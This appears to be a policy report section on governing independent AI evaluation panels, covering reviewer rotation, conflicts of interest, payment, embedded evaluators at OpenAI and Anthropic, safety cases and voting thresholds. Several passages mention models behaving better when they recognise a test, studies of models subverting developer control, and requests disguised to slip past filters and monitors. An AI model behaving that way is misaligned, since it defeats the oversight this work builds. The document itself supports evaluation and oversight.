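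The study tests moving reviewers between companies by having two agencies take turns, with the same agency returning after the other had finished, so it provides no evidence on how long an individual should serve. It does show how alternation can go wrong when reviewers have different standards. An AI developer that knew a lenient team was due in spring could schedule its riskiest release for then. Choosing the team at random would keep the developer from knowing which was next, but the two teams would still reach different conclusions about the same model. They would have to agree on how to grade concerns before taking turns, and could occasionally review the same case separately to check that they still agreed.

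### Bribery experiments

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested in a laboratory whether changing partners makes bribery harder. The participants, mostly students in Bonn, played either a firm or a public official for 30 rounds, although the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, an invented currency, and the official received triple any amount they accepted. The official then chose between two options. One gave the firm 20 talers more than the other and the official 6 fewer, and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted payment also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned in the game.

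In one version the same two people played together throughout. In the other, the computer matched firms and officials at random in every round.

| Result | Fixed pairs | New partners each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official made the harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Offers fell by almost half and harmful decisions by two-thirds. Harmful decisions fell partly because offers did, and partly because officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour. A firm that expected to meet the same official again could reward a helpful decision in the next round, which gave the official a reason to be helpful.

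In later experiments, rotation reduced corrupt behaviour by officials more consistently than it reduced bribery by firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers, and that German firms also offered bribes less often. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, tested officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

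These experiments test something between moving reviewers from company to company and drawing them at random for each case. They probably exaggerate the benefit of rotation for an expert panel, because the officials' task was so trivial that a newcomer could do it as well as a veteran. Abbink points out that his experiment did not measure the drawbacks of rotation, such as training and lost knowledge. An AI developer is also more likely to offer good access, interesting data or another invitation than a bribe, and the reviewer may not notice that these are affecting their judgement. The experiment is still relevant to an evaluator who depends on being invited back, because the expectation of future dealings sustains the exchange of favours.

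### Auditors

Company auditors often work for many years with the same client, which pays them. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must hand it over after five years, but most of the team and its files stay in place. The EU goes further and makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their audit firm, normally after ten years, which removes everyone who knows the client.

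Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied the corrections that auditors in China required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A newcomer might well spot things that a predecessor had stopped noticing. The increase in the last year came before the newcomer arrived, probably because the departing partner took more care knowing that someone else would soon read the files.

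The American results give less support for rotation. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used data from the US audit regulator and found no decline in audit quality as a partner's time with a client lengthened. They also found little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved the audit. If quality does not decline within five years, a five-year limit prevents little harm. The study cannot show whether quality would decline if a partner stayed for fifteen years.

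Changing the whole firm looks worse. Italy has long required it after nine years, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that accounts there were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. Nearly all the large audit firms surveyed by the US General Accounting Office in 2003 expected a change to raise first-year costs by more than 20%. These firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but a new firm does have to learn the client's business from the beginning. If an AI panel needed three years to recover from each change of evaluator, it would never catch up, because the developer would have replaced its models several times by then.

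### Tour limits for nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed *resident inspectors* at nuclear plants since 1978. They work there full-time and see the same managers and engineers nearly every day. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant but not how long someone can be a resident inspector (NRC 2013), so inspectors move between plants without having to leave the profession.

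The NRC has had trouble deciding how long a resident inspector's tour should last. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) describes the early changes, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the latest.

| Date | Limit at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Fear that inspectors would lose their objectivity |
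| 1981 | 5 years | Difficulty in recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | None fixed | GAO's warning about the loss of experienced staff |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Savings on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Vacancies that were hard to fill |

GAO noted that inspectors typically took one to two years to get to know a plant fully. With a three-year limit, they might have only one year at full proficiency.

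Many inspectors left long before the five-year limit. If everyone had stayed for five years, their average time at the current plant would have been about 2.5 years. In November 1997 it was 2.13 years for senior residents and 1.36 for other residents, according to Callan. The share of residents leaving the programme each year had doubled from 11% in 1994 to 22% in 1997. Of the 17 who left the NRC altogether in 1997, only one retired. Some may have left because they expected a compulsory move, which in 1983 cost an inspector an estimated $7,700. A panel whose members leave early will have less experience than the *T*/2 rule predicts, and a strict limit could cause such early departures.

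After nearly fifty years, there is good evidence that moving inspectors is expensive but almost none on whether it keeps them objective. Callan wrote that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but he gave no measurements. The NRC has told its staff to assess its 2025 changes, but only for their effect on recruitment and retention.

The NRC has other safeguards besides tour limits. Under its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, resident inspectors spend at least a week a year inspecting another plant, and managers watch each inspector at work once a year where practicable. A manual that the NRC (2026) updated in June also allows about three months for the departing inspector to hand over to a successor. An AI panel could easily copy all of these measures.

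Someone still has to make sure that inspectors' visits to other plants happen. The NRC (2026) gave itself a red rating for 2025 on "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", a measure that presumably covers these visits. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) also investigated inconsistent guidance on tours and objectivity. The NRC's 2013 guidance stated the seven-year limit, but the March 2025 edition omitted it, although the limit still applied. A panel should write down all its limits in one place.

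### Rotation for AI reviewers

These studies all examine reviewers who change companies or partners, and none tests what happens when a standing panel replaces its members or moves them between divisions. The case for term limits on an AI panel therefore rests mainly on reasoning, including the model above, and on the need to protect the panel from whoever appoints it.

AI also affects the best term length in two ways. Members' knowledge goes out of date quickly, which raises *b* because it lowers their value each year, as familiarity does. Experienced AI researchers may also learn the panel's work faster than a nuclear inspector learns a plant. With a learning time of six months and a yearly loss of 0.2, the model gives a best term of only 2.2 years.

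The shortage of qualified people favours longer terms. A panel of twelve with two-year terms would need six new members a year, and many candidates work for the companies under review. With four-year terms, it would need three. If finding each replacement takes half a year's work, the best term in the fast-learning case rises from 2.2 to about 3.2 years. Staggered terms of three or four years therefore look sensible, and the choice between them matters little. Barring consecutive terms would stop members from trying to please whoever reappoints them. Because experts are scarce, former members could return after a few years away.

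A panel can also help its members keep their knowledge current without replacing anyone. For example, members could spend part of each year running tests at a public institute. For an expert whose skills were slipping, this would be more useful than a rule that removed them and left their seat empty.

Assignments to one company should be shorter than terms on the panel. A reviewer could reasonably follow a developer for two years and then hand over to a colleague, with a few months' overlap. For each serious case, the panel would add a second reviewer, chosen at random from qualified members who have not recently worked with that developer. The regular reviewer would know where to find the logs and whom to ask, while the second reviewer would have no relationship with the developer to protect. If the Chinese audit results apply here, the regular reviewer would also work more carefully, knowing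 that a colleague would soon read the file.

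## Conflicts of interest, payment and control over publication

Rotation limits how long a reviewer deals with one company, but a reviewer may already own shares in that company or hope to work there when their term begins. A *conflict of interest* exists when a reviewer stands to gain or lose from a conclusion, whether or not this changes their judgement. Reviewers with no money at stake can be biased too, but rules work best on interests that somebody can list and check.

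### How reviewers come to depend on developers

| What the reviewer depends on | Main safeguard | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the review | A common fund that pays a fee set in advance | Somebody has to fill the fund |
| Future work | Assignment by a third party, and a cooling-off period before taking a job with the developer | Long bans put off scarce experts |
| Shares in the developer | Sale before appointment, or recusal | Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly |
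| Other business with the developer | A ban on other large contracts | It excludes many big firms |
| Access to models | A legal right of access | Few laws grant one |
| Permission to publish | Editorial independence, with cuts only for real secrets | The two sides may disagree about what is secret |

A *cooling-off period* is a fixed time that a person must wait between working for a company and reviewing it, in either order. Disclosure is useful in every row of the table because it helps readers judge how cautiously to treat a conclusion, but it does not remove the reviewer's interest.

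*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends most of these safeguards, along with standard contract terms that would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company, but other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed them, because the field is small and many of its experts hold such shares. This carries some risk, since a junior member may run the test on which the whole conclusion depends. Cooling-off periods would apply to moves in both directions between developers and auditors. If a long period would exclude too many people, someone who had recently left a developer could still work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which test models for developers, so they have a stake in the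 growth of auditing as well as direct knowledge of its problems.

A firm that reviews only advanced AI would struggle to meet the limits other professions place on income from one client, which are often 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If every client pays the same, a firm needs at least ten clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. A large consultancy would easily meet the usual limits, because one developer's safety reviews would be a tiny part of its income, but it is also more likely to have other business with the developer. A strict income limit could therefore favour large consultancies, while a ban on other business with the developer would exclude many of them.

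Some evaluators depend on the developer even though they take no money from it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and free use of AI companies' products gave it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. METR also shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some METR employees have close personal relationships with them. Paying METR from a common fund would not remove these ties or its reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

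SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had a similar problem with time. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but it got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed why. Readers could allow for the short deadline, but they still had only a four-day evaluation to rely on.

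Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit. The money could come from insurers, large customers, or a regulator's fund supported by an industry levy. They do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works. Insurers have good reason to want accurate results, but only about harms that their policies cover, so an insurer that excludes catastrophic damage has little reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risk.

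### What recusal does to a panel

Suppose a panel has 60 members, as the EU's does, and 15 of them have a conflict involving one developer. If the panel draws a team of five at random, the chance that none of the five has a conflict is:

C(45,5) / C(60,5) = 1,221,759 / 5,461,512 ≈ 22%

Here C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. About 78% of five-person teams would lose at least one member to recusal, and about 9% would lose three or more, leaving at most two people to do the work.

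The share of teams without conflicts depends heavily on how a panel defines a conflict. If an AI panel also counted ties to competitors of the developer under review, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did in its Microsoft review, a tie to any developer could disqualify a member from every developer's cases. The number of conflicted members might then rise from 15 to 30, in which case only 2.6% of randomly chosen teams would be free of conflicts.

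The obvious improvement is to remove the conflicted members before the draw. Every team then has five members and no declared conflicts. Whether this reduces the panel's expertise depends on who the 15 are. If ten of the 60 members specialize in how models are trained, 61% of teams drawn without screening would include at least one specialist. Screening barely changes that figure if conflicts are spread evenly across disciplines. But people who know how to train advanced models have often learned it at the companies under review. If eight of the ten specialists are among the 15, screening leaves two in the draw, and only 21% of teams would include at least one.

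If each discipline had a reserved seat, every team would include one of the two. Those two would then have to share all of that developer's cases, which is a reason to keep using the other eight in some way. The panel could question them as witnesses, with their interests on record, but exclude them from drafting and voting.

Screening also depends on honest declarations. If three of the 45 members cleared by screening are hiding a conflict, about 30% of teams will include at least one of them. Someone therefore has to check the declarations, at least for the members drawn for a team.

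### Strict rules at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on food risks. Its panels of outside scientists assess products such as pesticides, additives and genetically modified crops, and it has argued with its critics for years about how much contact these experts may have with industry. In 2012 the chair of its management board, Diána Bánáti, left to run the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded by food and chemical companies. The same year the EU's Court of Auditors examined EFSA and three other agencies and concluded that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in 2013 that more than half of EFSA's experts had ties to industry. In 2017 the group found that the share was still 46%.

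EFSA adopted stricter rules in 2017. Experts may not hold investments in companies that their panel's work affects. They generally have to wait two years after working for or advising such a company before joining the panel. No more than a quarter of the research budget they manage may come from the private sector.

The main complaint about such rules is that they exclude the best-informed people. The toxicologist who knows most about a pesticide may well have studied it with the manufacturer's money, and governments often encourage academics to work with industry. EFSA accepts that expertise comes from experience and that an interest is not always a conflict. Campaigners, however, complain that the rules are too lax. EFSA judges an expert's interests against the remit of the particular panel, so someone who has advised a company on one product can sit on a panel that deals with another.

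It is hard to say how much expertise EFSA has lost because of the rules. The European Commission reported in 2018 that EFSA had trouble attracting experts, but that could also be because panel work takes a lot of time and brings little reward to the experts or their employers. There is also no good evidence on whether EFSA's opinions have become better or worse since it tightened the rules.

EFSA can still invite people it excludes as *hearing experts*, who answer a panel's questions but take no part in its deliberations or drafting. For AI, this looks safer than the subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues suggest, because the expert writes none of the analysis. An AI panel should probably not copy EFSA's two-year wait, because an engineer's knowledge of the company would be outdated by the end of it. A one-year wait for full membership, with hearings in the meantime, would let the panel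 use more of what the engineer knows.

### Changing who pays: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how reviewers are paid comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how environmental auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

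Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The system had strong formal safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant (the most common kind in the study) cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The three-year limit did not help much, presumably because the next auditor also needed to please the plant.

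The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
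- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' results. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of these false readings were only just within the limit. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system, which puts them at about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

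About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. The biggest reductions came at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for plants far above the limit.

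The experiment could not isolate how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the same package. The parts also support one another. If a common fund pays auditors more but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the money and take bribes as well. If somebody checks the readings but plants still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency continue to win business. An auditor who is assigned at random but paid too little may skip the measurements. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy payments helped in their own right, but it came from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. Separating the effects properly would have required groups of plants with different combinations of the four parts.

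An AI regulator could copy the first two parts fairly directly, although it would have fewer auditors to choose from. In the first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms for two of its regions. NPR reports that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and many of them specialise. A random draw for a biological weapons test might be between two or three groups, and the developer would have to trust each of them with its secrets.

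Re-measurement would be harder to copy. Two competent laboratories should get similar results from the same chimney, but competent evaluators can differ considerably on the same model if one has better tools or more time. Basing their pay on agreement could punish an evaluator who finds a danger that the other team missed. A safer approach would be for a second team to repeat a sample of the tests on a preserved copy of the model, to confirm that the first team ran them as described, without tying pay to the results.

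The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish violations the auditors found, and the United States has no such regulator for advanced AI. For an unpaid evaluator such as METR, which depends on developers for access, assignment by a body that can require that access would help more than the fund.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators in his company with access close to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

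Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that the press releases about the appointment did not address this possible conflict.

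Accenture profits from both jobs, even if different people do them. A damaging report from Faculty could make Anthropic's products harder for Accenture to sell, and Faculty's managers would know that. At the least, the companies should have disclosed the relationship when they announced the appointment.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions, also in September, in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. They also argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses, a condition that Accenture does not appear to meet.

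### Talks over editorial control

The promises of editorial freedom soon conflicted with the companies' worries about trade secrets. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one of them might take its secrets to a rival. By 8 October Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have softened.

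Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

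Anthropic's distinction between new and established evaluators protects the established ones, which need it least. A new firm is trying to win its next contract and has no track record to support it in a dispute, so it is the most likely to soften a conclusion the company dislikes. It is unclear whether Faculty counts as new.

A company's right to redact a report is narrower than a right to approve its publication, but the two can overlap because the details a company most wants to keep secret, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones that explain why the model is dangerous. One existing contract, seen by Reuters, can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

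The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and banning evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. The ban is reasonable for individuals, who could carry secrets from one developer to the other without meaning to. If it covered whole organisations, each evaluator would end up depending on a single developer, and METR could not continue to examine OpenAI's models while it investigates Anthropic's incidents.

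### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The four have quite different assignments.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
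| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for its results | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the inner workings of the models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

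The terms on publication are better than the October reports suggested. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for cooling-off periods, disclosing conflicts of interest and settling disputes.

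Stricter terms apply to conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for most of June, for example, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or a record that proves it before publishing. The rule prevents one employee's mistake from becoming a published finding. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This makes the rule much less harmful than a plain ban, though readers may not learn what the engineer said.

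The deal is weaker on access. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which employees they talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in a report reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

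These limits fall well short of the access that Altman promised. Assessors most need to hear from employees who have concerns, but those employees can now speak to them only with their employer's knowledge, and some may not take the risk. In October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard about the dismissals have a reason to stay silent.

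Because the contracts are short, the assessors also have to hope they are invited back. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Transluce's six-week assessment falls well short of that, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027. As thezvi reads them, none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

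A better contract would run for a fixed period of at least a year, and the developer could end it early only for a serious breach confirmed by an outside arbitrator. The assessor could speak to any employee in confidence. The developer would have a short, fixed time to request cuts, with a reason for each. Disagreements would be settled by someone whom neither side employs, who would need to read the full text. Brundage and colleagues describe a precedent in which METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable.

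## How a panel signs off an evaluation

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still approve a dangerous model if it accepts weak evidence. Good procedure reduces that risk, mainly by requiring the developer to state exactly what it claims and the reviewers to decide, before they see the results, what would count against that claim.

### From claim to opinion

The developer first sends the panel a claim and the evidence for it. The claim needs to specify the version of the model, its safeguards, its users and the harm in question, because a claim that a model is "safe" is too vague to test. For example, a developer might claim that version 4 of its coding agent, which business customers will use with its filters on, will not enable an unskilled criminal to break into a well-defended company network.

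The panel then decides how to test the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend *pre-registration*, writing down the questions, the measurements and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results. If the panel has already decided that more than two break-ins in 50 attempts would disprove the claim, and the testers break in four times, the developer can't reply that five would have been acceptable.

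Next, reviewers read the evidence and send written questions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, meaning that they count the missing evidence against the company. This gives a panel without subpoena power some leverage.

The panel cannot repeat every test. It should repeat the ones the claim most depends on, plus a few chosen at random so that the developer cannot prepare only for the obvious ones. It also needs some tasks of its own, because the model may have trained on published ones. Reviewers must confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers will get. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Comparing test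 results with logs of ordinary use would catch some of these differences in behaviour.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A panel that runs out of time should narrow its conclusion without lowering its standard. For instance, it could approve a release to a few hundred vetted customers and decide on the general release later.

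The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors. The panel records any objections and its answers to them, and then the members vote. Brundage and colleagues want the final report to state its scope, anything the auditors excluded and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning.

A sign-off should also contain conditions, an expiry rule and any dissent. For the coding agent, the panel might require that the filters stay on and that staff review security alerts within an hour. The approval might expire after six months, or as soon as the developer gives the agent new tools. A member who thought the practice networks were too easy could say so in a signed dissent, and the next panel would know what to test first.

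The panel also needs a verdict for inconclusive evidence. Like a refusal, this verdict withholds approval, because the developer has the burden of proof. But the developer then has to run a better test, whereas after a refusal it may have to redesign the model.

### What reviewers attack in a safety case

A developer can organise its evidence as a safety case, as reactor designers do for British inspectors. It starts with the main claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The case for the coding agent might include these:

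- A filter blocks 95% of requests for help with a break-in.
- A separate monitor stops 95% of the requests that the filter misses, so only 1 in 400 gets through.
- Working alone, the agent failed in all 300 attempts to break into a practice network.

The figure of 1 in 400 is right only if the monitor catches requests that got past the filter as often as it catches others. A criminal who disguises a request as a routine security check may get past both, in which case as many as 1 in 20 could get through. Reviewers should test the monitor on requests that have already passed the filter.

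The 300 failures also don't rule out a low success rate. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts would have about a 5% chance of failing all 300. The result makes a success rate much above 1% unlikely, but an agent with a 1% rate would still succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. The result applies only to networks like the one tested.

Omissions are harder to find. This safety case does not mention a thief who copies the model's weights and runs it without the filter or the monitor, or an unfiltered version that the developer's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes *abstraction errors*, in which a correct finding about one part of a company's work leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Auditors can examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one, check the security of the public product but not of the weights, or assume that safe components make a safe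 system.

A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people stop looking for the danger. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had produced a safety case for the Nimrod fleet shortly before. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and left many hazards unresolved. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because of its long service record. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, had signed off the work when it should not have.

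As a safeguard, an AI panel could ask one member to write the strongest case against the claim. It could also refuse to vote until a named person has dealt with each open hazard or accepted it in writing.

### Four levels of assurance

The strength of a panel's conclusion depends on how much its members could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

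| Level | Time and cost | Access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, through the interface that software developers use, and some internal information | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
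| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | One or more systems in greater depth, decision records and staff from several departments | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that defeats the monitoring |
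| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware as well, with unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The level describes confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could reach a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is a serious weakness even when the company is honest, because in some of the 2026 incidents the developer did not know for weeks what its agents had done. AAL-1 could support a limited release, but a panel should want at least AAL-2 before it signs off a powerful agent for general use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Apollo Research's four-month assessment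 at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but OpenAI controls which employees Apollo meets, which would weaken any conclusion about how the company makes decisions.

Technical problems, such as proving that a company has declared all its large training runs, are a bigger obstacle to higher levels than money. Even a cost of $5 million a year is only 0.15% of the spending of a developer that puts $10 billion into AI over three years. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties and might suit an agreement between the United States and China.

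At any level, a conclusion applies only to the system the auditors examined. Further training may give the model an ability it lacked during the test. Its behaviour can also change without any change to the weights if the developer connects a new tool, relaxes a filter or rewrites the standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to become invalid when one of them changes. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

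There is no agreement on how large a change must be to trigger a new review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced models, gives examples of a "substantial modification", including the release of a model's weights or a new feature that calls for a fresh risk assessment. It leaves the detailed criteria to a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce. A panel could set its own simple rule that further training, new tools, weaker safeguards or a new group of users would end the approval, while a stricter filter would need only a notice. When an approval ends, the developer could go back to the approved version until the panel has examined the new one.

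### How many votes to require

Suppose that nine panel members each have a 70% chance of judging a model correctly, and that their errors are independent. The chance that a majority is right is:

Σ C(9,*k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9−*k*), for *k* from 5 to 9, ≈ 90%

This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. If members are right more often than not and judge independently, a larger panel is more likely to be right. Adding members has the opposite effect when they are wrong more often than not. If each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the model is unlike anything they have seen, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

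It is less realistic to assume that the nine members always judge independently than that they sometimes follow a shared judgement. If all nine follow one shared judgement half the time, and that judgement is right 70% of the time, the majority is right in about 80% of cases (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70%), compared with about 90% if they always judged independently.

| Members | Majority right if all judge independently | Majority right if all follow a shared judgement half the time |
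|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 15 | 95% | 82% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% |

With the shared judgement, even an infinitely large panel would be right only 85% of the time. A panel of nine would gain more from reducing shared error than from adding members.

A simple majority also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Let *p* be the chance that the model is unsafe, *A* the cost of approving an unsafe model and *R* the cost of refusing a safe one. Approval has the lower expected cost when:

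*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *R*, or *p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If approving an unsafe model is as harmful as rejecting a safe one, the panel should approve when the chance that the model is unsafe is below 50%. If a wrong approval is nine times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the limit falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, the limit falls to 1%.

The next table converts these limits into numbers of votes. We assume that half the models that reach the panel are unsafe, and that the nine members vote independently and are each right 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe.

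| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe models approved | Safe models refused | Chance that a model with exactly this many votes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 30% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27% | 7.3% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 54% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 80% | 0.3% |
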